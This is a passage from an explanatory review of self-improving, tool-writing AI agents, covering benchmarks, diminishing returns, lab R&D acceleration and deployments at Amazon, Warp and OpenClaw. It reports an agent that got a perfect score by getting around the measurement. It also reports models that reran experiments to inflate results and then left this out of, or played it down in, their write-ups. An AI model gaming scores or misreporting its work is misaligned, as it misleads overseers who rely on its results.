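Agents evolved on one benchmark also beat the original agent on the other. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the original. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the original.

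Changing the model gave mixed results:

| Benchmark | New model | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The gains on SWE-bench suggest that the original harness was limiting the newer models. On Polyglot, each Claude model solved only about three more of the 225 problems with the evolved harness. That harness had evolved with o3-mini, so most of its changes may have compensated for that model's weaknesses.

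In a separate experiment, one version of the agent earned a perfect score by getting around the measurement instead of solving the problem.

### What the SWE-bench scores mean now

SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its value as a test. Zhang and colleagues already thought models had probably seen the benchmark in training. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI said in February 2026 that models had seen some of the problems, and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions.

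The final scores of 50% and 53% are therefore poor measures of general programming ability. The gains are more informative, because each system used the same models and the same problems before and after. But a better harness can help a model turn a partly memorized solution into a working one, so the gains might be smaller on unfamiliar problems. Polyglot is less widely used and less likely to be in the training data, so the Darwin Gödel Machine's 16.5-point gain on the full benchmark is the more reliable figure.

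The starting agents are also out of date. Coding agents now normally come with an editor that can change part of a file, so an agent that starts from a good harness has fewer easy improvements to find. This may be one reason Wang, Zhu and colleagues found no advantage from automatic harness editing on command-line tasks when budgets were equal.

### Successors in 2026

Most later systems keep the archive but change how the search uses it. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates a version by its descendants' results as well as its own, and Group-Evolving Agents combine different branches of the archive.

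*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the highest scores. Earlier systems usually based each change on a single failed attempt. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also compare an agent's attempts at two tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. These comparisons use records already in the archive, so they need no extra test runs.

A simple example shows why this could help. Suppose a task depends on five parts of the harness and fails because one of them is faulty. An agent that picks one of the five at random has a 20% chance of finding the fault. If a second task fails for the same reason and depends on only two of those parts, the chance rises to 50%. Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for a simplified model of an agent. Their simulation also shows faster progress, but it takes the size of the advantage as an input, so it can't measure the advantage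 in a real agent.

The system raised the Polyglot score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, from 50.8% to 93.3%, which is higher than GPT-5's score. A better harness can therefore still make a large difference to a 2026 model. However, the agent evolved on Polyglot tasks, so the score may partly reflect practice on the same problems. The evolved harness also scored 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though much of that result could be due to the stronger model.

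#### Hyperagents

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of whether a self-improving agent gets better at making improvements. Some of its researchers also worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which the agent could edit its own code but not the step where o1 suggested what to change. *Hyperagents* puts the part that solves tasks and the part that proposes changes into a single program, all of which the agent can edit. The researchers ran each method five times and used held-out tasks for the final scores.

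This extra freedom brought no clear advantage in coding. The median score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, compared with 30.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

The new system was more useful than the original Darwin Gödel Machine outside coding. Its median score was 71.0% on a task that involved predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The original scored zero because its instructions were written for coding. It scored 59.0% after people adapted those instructions, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. The new system can therefore replace some of this manual work, but it hasn't clearly produced better results.

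Zhang and colleagues measured the improver separately by moving agents from earlier runs to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They kept the improver fixed, let it produce up to 50 new versions of the grader, and measured the gain on held-out problems.

| Moved from earlier runs | Median gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points | 0 to 13 |
| Only the part that solves tasks | 10 points | 0 to 56 |
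| Only the improver | 62 points | 55 to 66 |
| Both | 63 points | 54 to 63 |

The experienced improver was clearly better than the original. It had added a record of how each version performed and a memory of which changes had worked, and both could be useful in any subject.

The gain is misleadingly large, though, because the original grader scored zero for giving its answers in the wrong format. An improver that had learned to fix this elsewhere could gain many points without improving the grader's judgements. When Zhang and colleagues instead started with ProofAutoGrader, a working grader designed by people, 200 rounds raised its score on the held-out problems from 67% to 70%. Its accuracy on the whole benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%.

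The early lead also shrank when the improver could keep changing. After 200 rounds, agents that started with an experienced improver reached a median of 64%, and those that started from scratch reached 61%. The difference was not statistically significant. Starting with an experienced improver made the search faster at first but didn't clearly lead to a better final grader.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that they have not shown self-accelerating improvement. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, by Wu, Xu and colleagues, reaches the same conclusion about the field, but accepts that some systems have become better at producing improvements in limited settings. In the main Hyperagents experiments, people still chose the tasks, and fixed code selected which versions to build on and determined how to score them.

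## Why gains level off over many rounds

Self-improving agents often make large gains in the first few rounds and then slow down or stop, for four main reasons. An agent tends to fill its most common gaps first, so the gaps that remain matter less. Its underlying model stays the same, which limits the gaps it can notice and what it can build to fill them. Luck in small tests can make a new version look better than it is, so some of the early gain may not be real. A mistaken lesson from an early round can also mislead the agent in every later one.

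A laboratory that uses AI to build better models also runs out of easy improvements, but the model it uses can change. The best available evidence suggests that progress at one such laboratory is speeding up.

### The most common gaps come first

Suppose an office makes 100 kinds of request, and the $k$-th most common kind is $1/k$ times as frequent as the most common one. If the agent builds one tool for each kind, starting with the most common, the share of requests that its first $n$ tools cover is

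$$C(n) = \frac{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}}{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{100}}.$$

The first ten tools cover 56% of requests. The next ten add 13 percentage points, and the ten after that add 8. The last seventy together add only 23 points.

Each new tool also gives the agent one more chance to pick the wrong one. Suppose this costs one percentage point of success per tool. The $k$-th tool adds about $19.3/k$ points, so growth stops paying after about 19 tools:

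| Tools in the library | Requests covered | Lost through wrong selection | Requests handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56.5% | 10 points | 46.5% |
| 19 | 68.4% | 19 points | 49.4% |
| 30 | 77.0% | 30 points | 47.0% |
| 50 | 86.7% | 50 points | 36.7% |
| 100 | 100% | 100 points | 0% |

This is only an illustration, and a good search tool could make the penalty much smaller. The shape of the curve also depends on how common each kind of request is. If all 100 kinds were equally common, each tool would add one percentage point of coverage, and growth would not slow down. Competition mathematics is an even harder case because agents almost never reuse a saved lemma.

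Rare gaps also take longer to appear. In the example, the most common kind of request makes up about 1 in 5 requests, and the least common about 1 in 519. An agent that builds a tool only when it needs one could therefore go months without adding anything useful.

The evidence from repeated rounds fits this account when the agent starts out strong. *MemoHarness* (2026) describes a system that revised an agent's harness over ten rounds. On LiveCodeBench, a test of competition programming, the score levelled off almost immediately and then varied within a band of about four points. In one comparison, the original harness already scored 90.0%, which left few failures to fix, and the final one scored 96.7%. SEAR's libraries for robots similarly added little where the model already succeeded more than 80% of the time.

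A stronger model can leave a self-improving agent with fewer easy gains to make. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) retested Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, two methods that let an agent save written lessons from its tasks. In the original tests, Agent Workflow Memory raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate from 32.7% to 36.3% on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites. ReasoningBank raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 46.7% to 53.9% on a subset of those tasks.

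Ye and colleagues used GPT-5-mini and a better harness, and their agent scored 54.8% without any saved lessons, more than either of the earlier agents had scored with them. Adding lessons with Agent Workflow Memory lowered the score by 0.7 points, and adding them with ReasoningBank raised it by 1.5, which could be chance. The agent still had room to improve, since people complete 78% of these tasks. The newer model could probably already do much of what the older agents needed saved lessons for, although the change in harness may also have contributed.

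### What the fixed model can't do

Saved tools can make an agent more reliable at tasks it already solves sometimes, or let it solve tasks it never could before. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, call the first effect elicitation and the second expansion. If an agent learns from its successes over many rounds, elicitation gives it more examples of what it can already do, while expansion gives it something new to build on.

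To tell the two apart, Kim and colleagues ran each agent up to 128 times on every task and measured pass@k, the share of tasks it solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs on a task, the estimate for that task is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

If an agent succeeds in 2 of 10 runs, a random 5 of those runs have a 78% chance of including at least one success (pass@5). A harness that raises pass@1 but leaves pass@128 unchanged makes the agent more reliable without extending the range of tasks it can solve.

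Claude Opus 5 rewrote the harnesses of smaller models over 20 rounds, with up to two new versions per round. On LawBench, where the model predicts criminal charges, the new harness raised GPT-OSS-20B's single-attempt score by 25.1 points. That put it 16.1 points ahead of GPT-OSS-120B with the original harness. But over 64 attempts, the larger model solved 60 of the 100 tasks and the smaller one 56.

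With its original harness, the smaller model had solved 53 tasks at least once. With the new harness, it solved 49 of these again, failed the other 4, and solved 7 new ones. The 49 tasks accounted for 21.0 of the 25.1 points gained, so most of the improvement was elicitation, meaning that the model more often solved tasks it could already solve.

The limit was clearest on the hard questions in HotpotQA, a benchmark in which the agent has to combine facts from several Wikipedia articles:

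| Model and harness | Average attempt | At least once in 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, improved harness | 56.9% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, harness improved mainly on hard questions | 59.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, original harness | 59.5% | 78.0% |

With its original harness, Qwen3-8B solved 70.7% of questions at least once. Concentrating on hard questions made the model succeed more often but didn't increase the number of questions it could solve. In one search, all 40 versions of the harness scored below the larger model on hard questions, no matter how many attempts were allowed.

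This is weaker evidence than 40 failures might suggest. The percentages are consistent with a set of 41 hard questions, so the larger model's lead in the last column would be only two questions. All 40 versions also came from the same search and were tested on the same questions.

A better harness can let an agent solve more problems when all the model lacks is information. One HotpotQA question asked who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original harness repeated the question in its second search, so it never found the article about the producer, George Litto, in 128 attempts. The improved harness searched for the name it had just found, reached the article in 125 attempts and answered correctly in 122.

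A tool that reads scanned files can help an invoice agent that can't open them. Tools help much less when the model mistakes the subtotal for the total.

The agent also needs to work out why it failed. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) divides the budget of a search into the cost of analysing failures and the cost of testing fixes:

$$B = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(b_t^{\text{analyze}} + b_t^{\text{evaluate}}\right).$$

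The paper concludes that the quality of the diagnosis is the bottleneck. Running more tests or extra rounds helps only if the model can propose good changes. Poor diagnoses were not always the model's fault. In early rounds, the researchers converted the agent's logs into a tidier format, which sometimes removed the details that explained a failure.

A stronger model can ease the limit by writing tools for a weaker one. For example, robot skills written by Claude Opus 5 helped GPT-5.6 Sol more than the skills it wrote itself. But in the experiments by Kim and colleagues, the smaller models still fell short on hard questions even though Opus 5 wrote all the harnesses. An agent that has to diagnose its own failures would probably do no better.

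### Luck that looks like progress

Suppose an agent produces ten versions of itself, all equally good, and tests each one on 60 tasks. Each version has a 50% chance of solving any task. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{60}} \approx 6.5 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The highest of ten such scores is, on average, about 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the top-scoring version appears about 10 points better than it is.

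A search that keeps the best version so far produces a convincing curve from luck alone:

| Equally good versions tested | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 53.6% |
| 5 | 57.5% |
| 10 | 59.9% |
| 20 | 62.1% |
| 40 | 63.9% |

The score rises quickly and then levels off, even though every version would score about 50% on new tasks. An agent that learned a lot at first and then stalled would produce the same curve.

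Real scores often vary less than the formula predicts, because some tasks are so easy or hard that the agent nearly always gets the same result. Ye and colleagues ran an agent without memory three times on 180 WebArena tasks involving GitLab, a website for managing code. The standard deviation between runs was 2.0 points, while the formula gives up to 3.7. Even with that much variation, the highest-scoring of ten equally good versions would appear about 3 points better than it is, which is as large as some published gains.

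Researchers can check for this by testing the chosen version on new tasks. In their equal-budget study of command-line tasks, Wang and colleagues selected a harness by its validation score and then ran it on a separate test set. The original harness scored 63.3%, and the evolved ones scored 64.5% and 63.0% in two comparisons, which was no significant gain. Running the search for more rounds also gave no consistent advantage over repeated attempts.

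A gain can disappear on new tasks even when it wasn't due to luck. Many of the edits that Wang and colleagues found were rules for particular tasks, such as the order in which to run certain commands. These rules could have improved performance on the tasks used in the search without helping on any others.

Kim and colleagues traced one such failure to a few lines of code in their improved harness, which chose a prompt based on the number and length of the possible labels. One prompt allowed several labels per answer, which suited LawBench because a defendant can face several charges. The harness used the same prompt for Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions that each have exactly one correct label. When a customer in the United States asked for a new card, the model gave two labels, so its answer was wrong even though one label was correct. On the three new datasets, the improved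 harness solved 6 to 11 points fewer tasks than the original over 64 attempts.

An agent can also exploit luck deliberately. Epoch AI asked agents to invent a better way to train a language model. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both struggled and began to repeat nearly identical training runs, which raised their best scores by chance. The logs show that both models recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up left out its reruns entirely.

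*An apple picking model for AI R&D* gives a similar example from Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project, in which agents repeatedly adjust how a model is trained. The changes that raised the score included small adjustments to the training settings, which may be real improvements, and changes to the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. A new seed can raise the score without improving the method.

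Better measurement can prevent some of these mistakes, and an agent can add it to its own harness. *BOXBOX* (2026) studies agents that try to make software run faster. In one case, the agent's harness gained a rule that when an apparent speedup was close to the measurement noise, the agent had to alternate between measuring the old version and the new one. That way, if the computer slows down halfway through the test, it affects both versions about equally.

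### Early lessons affect later rounds

An agent rereads its saved lessons in later tasks, so a mistake in one round can do lasting damage. A wrong lesson from task 5 of 100 can affect 95 later tasks, while one from task 90 can affect only ten.

Ye and colleagues provide the best direct evidence of this effect, using agents that saved written notes instead of code. The notes were produced with either Agent Workflow Memory, which records the steps of successful runs and puts all its notes in the prompt, or ReasoningBank, which draws more general lessons from both successes and failures and retrieves the most relevant ones for each task. In each case, the harness gave the model that wrote the notes the result of the run, so the model didn't have to judge whether the agent had succeeded.

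The researchers ran every experiment three times on groups of tasks from three web benchmarks and measured how much the results varied across runs, with and without memory. Memory increased the variation in 17 of 24 comparisons, reduced it in 5 and made no difference in 2. On the GitLab tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs rose from 4.4 points without memory to 7.8 with ReasoningBank. On map tasks, it rose from 2.8 to 8.3.

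Three runs give only a rough estimate of variation, so none of these increases is strong evidence on its own. Together they are stronger evidence, but they aren't fully independent because both methods are compared with the same 12 results without memory.

Task order also mattered. ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points on WebArena in the default order, but lost an average of 4.5 points when the researchers shuffled the tasks. In the first shuffled order, ReasoningBank scored 49.8% and Agent Workflow Memory scored 49.1%, compared with 54.8% for the agent without memory. Scores fell significantly in six of the eight combinations of method, benchmark and shuffled order.

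The default task order tends to run from easy to hard. In some groups of tasks, the agent without memory passed about 75% of the early tasks but less than 40% of those after task 150. An agent with memory could therefore collect sound lessons from easy tasks before it reached the hard ones. Real users won't arrange their requests this way, so results in the default order probably make these methods look better than they are.

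One wrong lesson came from the map tasks. The map website didn't always load in time, so the agent sometimes estimated distances with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere. Roads are rarely that direct, but the estimate was occasionally close enough to pass. The agent then saved the method as a useful lesson and applied it to later questions about travel time. The earlier it saved the lesson, the more often it retrieved it. Whether and when the agent saved the lesson was a matter of chance, which helps explain why identical agents got such different results.

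Other notes contained advice the agent could not follow. In some, the advice was to use an API, a direct connection to a website's software, although the agent could only use a browser. In others, it was to ask the user for confirmation, which could leave the agent waiting for a reply until its time ran out.

Ye and colleagues reduced the damage by giving the scoring rules and the browser's error messages to the model that wrote the notes, and by telling it which kinds of advice to avoid. ReasoningBank's score rose from 49.8% to 52.7% in the first shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the second. Both scores were still below the score of the agent without memory, so bad instructions and missing feedback explain only part of the loss.

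Saved code can spread mistakes in a similar way if a weak admission check lets faulty tools into the library. Poor early edits to a harness, as in SICA, can also spread mistakes. With an archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, a search can return to a version from before the mistake.

As another precaution, *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* recommends dividing the budget among several independent searches instead of running one long search. Each search may explore different changes, and a bad early decision affects only one of them. The final choice still needs new test tasks, because the best result from several searches can also be due to luck.

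### Gains that continue or come late

An agent may still improve after a few flat rounds. SICA's highest score came in round 14 of 15, although its scores were very noisy. The Darwin Gödel Machine made its gains over 80 rounds.

*MemoHarness* reports late gains on FinanceAgent, a financial analysis benchmark, where the success rate rose from 42.5% to a peak of 65.0% around rounds 8 and 9. The paper suggests that tasks with many steps can fail in many different ways, so useful repairs remain available for longer. This fits the example of the 100 kinds of request, since gains slow less when the gaps are closer to equally common.

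Luck probably explains some of the reported 22.5-point rise. The two percentages are consistent with a test of 40 tasks, on which the best of ten equally good versions would score about 12 points above its true success rate by chance. In a separate comparison, the final harness scored 76.7% and the original 60.0%. The researchers had chosen the final harness by its validation score, not its peak test score, so selection should have inflated this result less.

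Late gains can also occur because one change makes another useful. A tool that converts euros to dollars doesn't help the invoice agent until another tool records the currency of each invoice. A search that keeps only changes with an immediate benefit would discard the converter and might never find the combination.

New kinds of work can also restart the gains. If the office starts receiving customs forms, the agent has new gaps to fill, some of which come up often. It can then improve quickly for a while, even if its score on invoices stays flat.

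### A laboratory that improves its models

A tool-writing agent with a fixed model changes only its harness. An AI laboratory can also use today's model to help train a better one, which can then help train the next. A stall in the agent's gains therefore doesn't imply that the laboratory's gains will stall.

The most detailed outside evidence about a laboratory comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Its researchers reviewed internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed roughly 15 employees. They were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they tentatively attributed about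 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. On a simple reading, progress without that help would be about 1.2 times the old pace.

Both figures are uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other laboratories. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasons for attributing so much of the speed-up to AI. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

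Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the same report found no diminishing returns strong enough to prevent further acceleration. A laboratory can still run out of easy ideas, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how progress can continue as ideas become harder to find. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

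Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency of the training methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling overall progress requires methods to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. In a simple model, the rate of progress on methods, $R$, depends equally on research labour, $L$, and the compute available for experiments, $E$:

$$R = L^{1/2} E^{1/2}.$$

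With $E$ fixed, doubling $R$ takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much. The faster pace also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining that pace takes more and more labour. Cotra roughly estimates that AI would now have to make Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Staff have informally put the figure at about twelve.

Ten and twelve are close, but the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that labour and compute matter equally, and people may misjudge their own productivity. The model is more useful for showing what a tool-writing agent lacks. A laboratory can offset harder problems with more compute and a more capable LLM. An agent with a fixed LLM has to fill rare gaps with the same LLM it used to fill common ones, so it can compensate only by improving its library and harness.

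Epoch AI's experiment shows that agents could not yet do all of a laboratory's work alone. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. For comparison, Owen and Bye used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method by human researchers in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper.

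On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement after the researchers excluded the gains from repeated runs. The method also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when they compared scores after similar amounts of time. Sol's method seems to be copied from existing techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the SDPO paper. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to use it but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither fully solved the task, so the difficulty was in implementing an idea as well as coming up with one.

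These results are consistent with METR's, because METR studied a company whose researchers choose the problems and use AI to work on them faster, whereas Epoch AI tested agents that had to run a whole project alone. An agent can save a researcher weeks of programming even if it can't decide which experiment to try next. Epoch AI's test also covered only one invention, and Owen and Bye expect newer models to do far better than those of a year ago.

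## Tool-writing agents in daily use

The best evidence from daily use comes from an Amazon warehouse system whose generated tools made an agent faster and slightly more accurate. People had already decided which tools the agent needed and could check them against known answers. Agents that have to decide for themselves which tools they need save them more readily in a scheduled review than in the middle of a task. Builders also report a lot of upkeep. Saving tools creates security problems too, because one unsafe piece of code can affect many later tasks.

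### Alarms at an Amazon warehouse

*Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that diagnoses alarms and chooses responses at the outbound dock, a package's last stop in an Amazon fulfilment centre. A fault in one machine there can hold up the others within minutes. The agent follows a written procedure in the form of a decision tree, with 44 question nodes and 19 action nodes. For example, before it shuts down a robot with a faulty suction cup, it has to check that the remaining robots can handle the flow of packages, or that the faulty robot is making so many errors that running it is worse than stopping it.

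In the original version, a main agent worked through the tree and passed each question to a second agent, which wrote new code to query the warehouse's data. Each alarm involved three to ten questions, and the hardest alarms took more than 100 calls to the model. Much of this work was repetitive because the second agent kept translating the same instructions into nearly the same code.

Kujanpää and colleagues replaced it with one tool per question, built in advance:

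1. **Explore.** An agent answers the question for three past cases by writing and running code against the live data. The harness records the code, the data formats and whether each answer was right.
2. **Write.** GLM-4.7, an open model, reads the procedure and this record and writes a function. The function takes a warehouse and a time, and returns "true", "false" or "no data" with the measured value and the threshold.
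3. **Test.** The harness runs the function on 100 to 200 labelled cases.
4. **Repair.** The model diagnoses any failures and rewrites the function, for up to three rounds. The harness keeps the version that passes the most cases.

The researchers then tested each tool on a similar number of held-out cases and counted it as correct only if it got every one right.

| Information given to the model | Tools correct on every held-out case |
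|---|---|
| Written procedure only | 75.7% |
| Procedure and exploration record | 84.9% |
| Procedure and repair rounds | 89.3% |
| All three | 94.5% |

The exploration helps because the procedure leaves out details such as field names and how to treat missing values. In the library now in use, 42 of the 44 tools passed. The team also deployed the two that failed, because failing tools typically missed only one to three of about 200 cases.

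If a tool is missing or raises an error, the agent goes back to writing code for that question only. To preserve this ability, the researchers randomly removed some tools while training the small model that runs the agent. With all its tools switched off, the agent handled 96.9% of alarms correctly, about the same as an agent trained without tools (97.2%). A tool that returns a wrong answer without an error doesn't trigger the fallback.

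#### Speed, accuracy and cost

On 1,500 past alarms, the tools raised accuracy from 97.2% to 98.2% with Qwen3 32B and from 98.3% to 99.2% with GLM-4.5-Air, or about 15 fewer mistakes with each model. In the runs where the two versions disagreed, the code-writing agent sometimes used a similar but wrong measurement, or reached the right conclusion and then misreported it to the main agent.

In production with Qwen3 32B, the tools cut the median response time by 42% and the amount of text the model generated by 58%. The tools' short answers also made the second agent unnecessary. In a controlled test, letting the main agent call the tools directly cut the median time by a further 62%.

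This is a clear improvement by the standard of held-out success at equal or lower token use. Building the library took about 800,000 tokens, and each alarm now needs about 8,800 fewer output tokens, so the tools would save as many tokens as they took to build after roughly 90 alarms. They have already handled more than 5,000. The estimate is rough because it leaves out the engineers' time, the labelled cases and the training of the small model.

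#### What went wrong

Four of the 44 questions caused almost all the remaining errors in the tools. For three of them, neither the procedure nor the labelled cases covered unusual situations such as negative denominators. In tests with Claude Opus 4.6, adding such situations to the labelled cases raised the share of correct tools to 96.6%, and clarifying the procedure as well raised it to 99.9%.

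On the fourth question, repair made the tool worse. The tool had to average readings from a conveyor belt over five minutes. The first version was almost correct, but it left out readings from the exact start of the period and failed six cases. After two repairs, the tool averaged over ten minutes. It failed fewer cases but no longer followed the written rule.

Other faults came from the warehouse's data:

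- One field had a different data type in production. The code-writing agent had silently adapted to this, but the tool raised an error every time.
- One source reported all events so far, while the procedure referred to events still in progress. The tool passed its tests, then answered "true" suspiciously often in production.
- Another source switched without notice from percentages to decimals, so 75 became 0.75.

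Every call logs the tool's version, inputs and outputs, and a monitoring agent reads these logs in batches. It caught the last two faults by noticing unusual patterns of values. To fix a tool, the team reruns the building process, tests the new version on the held-out cases and has a person review it. The team can restore an old version just by changing the configuration, but has not yet needed to.

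### Repeated work with known answers

The Amazon agent avoided two of the hardest stages of the loop. People had already divided the work into 44 narrow questions, so the agent didn't have to detect a missing capability. Each question had its own tool, so the agent didn't have to search a library either. Avoiding these stages probably explains much of the contrast with Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's experiment, in which nearly all the saved tools failed on new inputs.

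The tools were easy to check because the researchers already had the answers. They had written a program that applied experts' logic for each question to historical data. That program couldn't run on the live data, which has a different format and more gaps, but people had already solved a version of every problem. Kujanpää and colleagues expect the method's main advantage over hand-written tools to be easier maintenance, because rerunning it takes less of an engineer's time than repairing each tool by hand.

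Other offices may need fewer labels. With five labelled cases per question, 91.8% of tools were correct. A version without labels, in which several candidate tools voted on the answers and other models reviewed the code, reached 91.6%.

Reading totals from invoices has most of the same advantages, because the work repeats, each answer is a number, and past payments provide the labels. Negotiating with a supplier has none of these advantages. But Kujanpää and colleagues have tested only one application, so we don't know how far the results extend to other repeated work.

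### Warp's loop

Many useful lessons have no numerical answer to check. Warp, a company that sells coding agents, uses its reviewers' comments instead. Lloyd, in *How to build a cloud software factory*, describes how this works for an agent that reviews code:

1. A developer proposes a change to the code, and the agent reviews it according to a skill file.
2. Developers reply to the agent's comments, sometimes to correct them.
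3. Once a day, another agent reads the day's replies and looks for anything worth remembering.
4. If it finds something, it proposes an edit to the skill file.
5. If a person approves the edit, the reviewing agent uses it from then on.

In Lloyd's example, a developer told the agent to prefer restructuring code over adding comments, and praised its suggestion to set a time limit on web requests. The daily agent then proposed an edit that covered both points.

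Warp's *Build a self-improving agent* applies the same loop to an agent that sorts bug reports, with a weekly review. The instructions limit the outer agent to one skill file that belongs to the project, and call for general principles instead of a rule for every case. They also warn against skipping the review, since a bad edit "creates more work than it saves".

Lloyd, who founded Warp, writes that the loop improves reviews over time, but gives no measurements and recommends adding some. Salesforce reports that in a similar effort, after a skill generator encoded the conventions that reviewers kept repeating, the time contributors needed to get their work accepted fell from three days to two. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could have contributed.

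### What builders observed

A developer at ngrok, a networking company, built a coding agent called bmo and used it for almost all coding work for two weeks. Over nearly 100 sessions, bmo gained 11 tools and seven skills. Its standing instructions told it to build a tool immediately whenever it ran into difficulty, but it built or substantially improved only two tools in the middle of other work. It put off the rest until a maintenance session, which took place after every ten ordinary ones.

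The agent also used the skill for recording the user's corrections only twice in more than 60 sessions, partly because a bug kept the harness from giving the model a proper description of it. Another skill, a set of three fixed questions at the end of each session, worked every time. The developer concluded that the agent could follow a procedure at a set moment but couldn't watch for opportunities while it was busy.

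It is hard to tell whether bmo's tools made it more reliable. The developer reports success rates of 80% to 100% for four of them and 84% for the general command tool, but the general tool's logs count 622 successes in 676 calls, which is 92%. The tools also did different jobs, and the file reader's rate fell from 96% to 88% over time. One clear gain was a tool for testing a web server, a job that had left the agent stuck until the developer stopped it by hand.

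*I Built a Self-Improving AI Agent. Here Is What Made It Learn* (Jozefiak, 2026) describes six months with a personal agent. Jozefiak first built a dashboard for managing the agent's tasks, which worked well for two or three months but needed constant attention and used a lot of tokens. Jozefiak eventually replaced it with Basecamp, a commercial project management program. The dashboard was Jozefiak's idea, so it isn't evidence of whether agents build tools unprompted, but software an agent had written would need the same upkeep.

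Jozefiak now relies on a system that saves corrections from ordinary conversation and turns recurring ones into permanent rules. Each correction appears on a card that Jozefiak can edit or reject, to keep the model from learning from its own mistaken reflections. In a summary of the report, Jozefiak gives a task success rate of 93.5%, with no earlier figure for comparison, and 22 corrections in 30 days, 18 of them in the last seven days. The system may have become better at catching corrections, or the agent may have needed more of them.

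#### Hermes Agent and OpenClaw

Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from Nous Research, saves skills without being asked. In CodeCut's *Hermes Agent Can Write Its Own Skills*, the tester asked it to fix a data-analysis script without mentioning skills. The agent fixed the script in 14 tool calls, then saved a skill for cleaning data. The tester didn't check whether the agent used the skill again.

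In *MerchantBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents run a simulated online shop, Hermes wrote a skill in 17 of 24 runs and reused 17 of the 18 skills at least once. The model made a large difference. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Hermes created a skill in all three runs and used it 10 to 17 times, while with Claude Opus 4.8 it created none. Some skills contained rules revised in light of evidence, and others were disorganised or duplicated. Hermes reused the skills only in the same shop, so the results don't show that a skill helps with different work.

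Hermes may save skills more readily than bmo because a separate process periodically reviews the conversation, so the agent doesn't have to interrupt its work. OpenClaw, another open-source agent, does something similar and can also write skills on request. In *My AI Agent Built Its Own Tools*, Chirs asked OpenClaw for a skill that lists popular GitHub projects and had it working within two minutes. Installing existing skills was harder, and 45 of the 55 optional ones failed on the first try.

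Both projects have had to automate the upkeep. Nous Research's *Curator* describes a program that archives skills an agent hasn't used for a set period and can merge similar ones if the user turns this on. Without it, according to the documentation, skills "pile up forever" as near-duplicates. The program manages only some of the library. In the documentation's sample output, it manages 43 skills and leaves out another 112, mostly because the agent wrote them during a conversation with the user.

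OpenClaw no longer requires a person to approve each new skill by default. An earlier documentation page, *Skill workshop plugin*, describes skill writing as experimental and switched off by default. In a later blog post, OpenClaw has a person approve each skill first, because a bad skill can affect many tasks while a bad answer affects only one. According to the current documentation, *Skill Workshop*, skills take effect immediately unless the user chooses to review drafts. This saves time, but a harmful skill can run before anyone has seen it. OpenClaw keeps the last ten versions of each skill so that the user can undo a change.

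### Security of generated tools

#### Packages and keys

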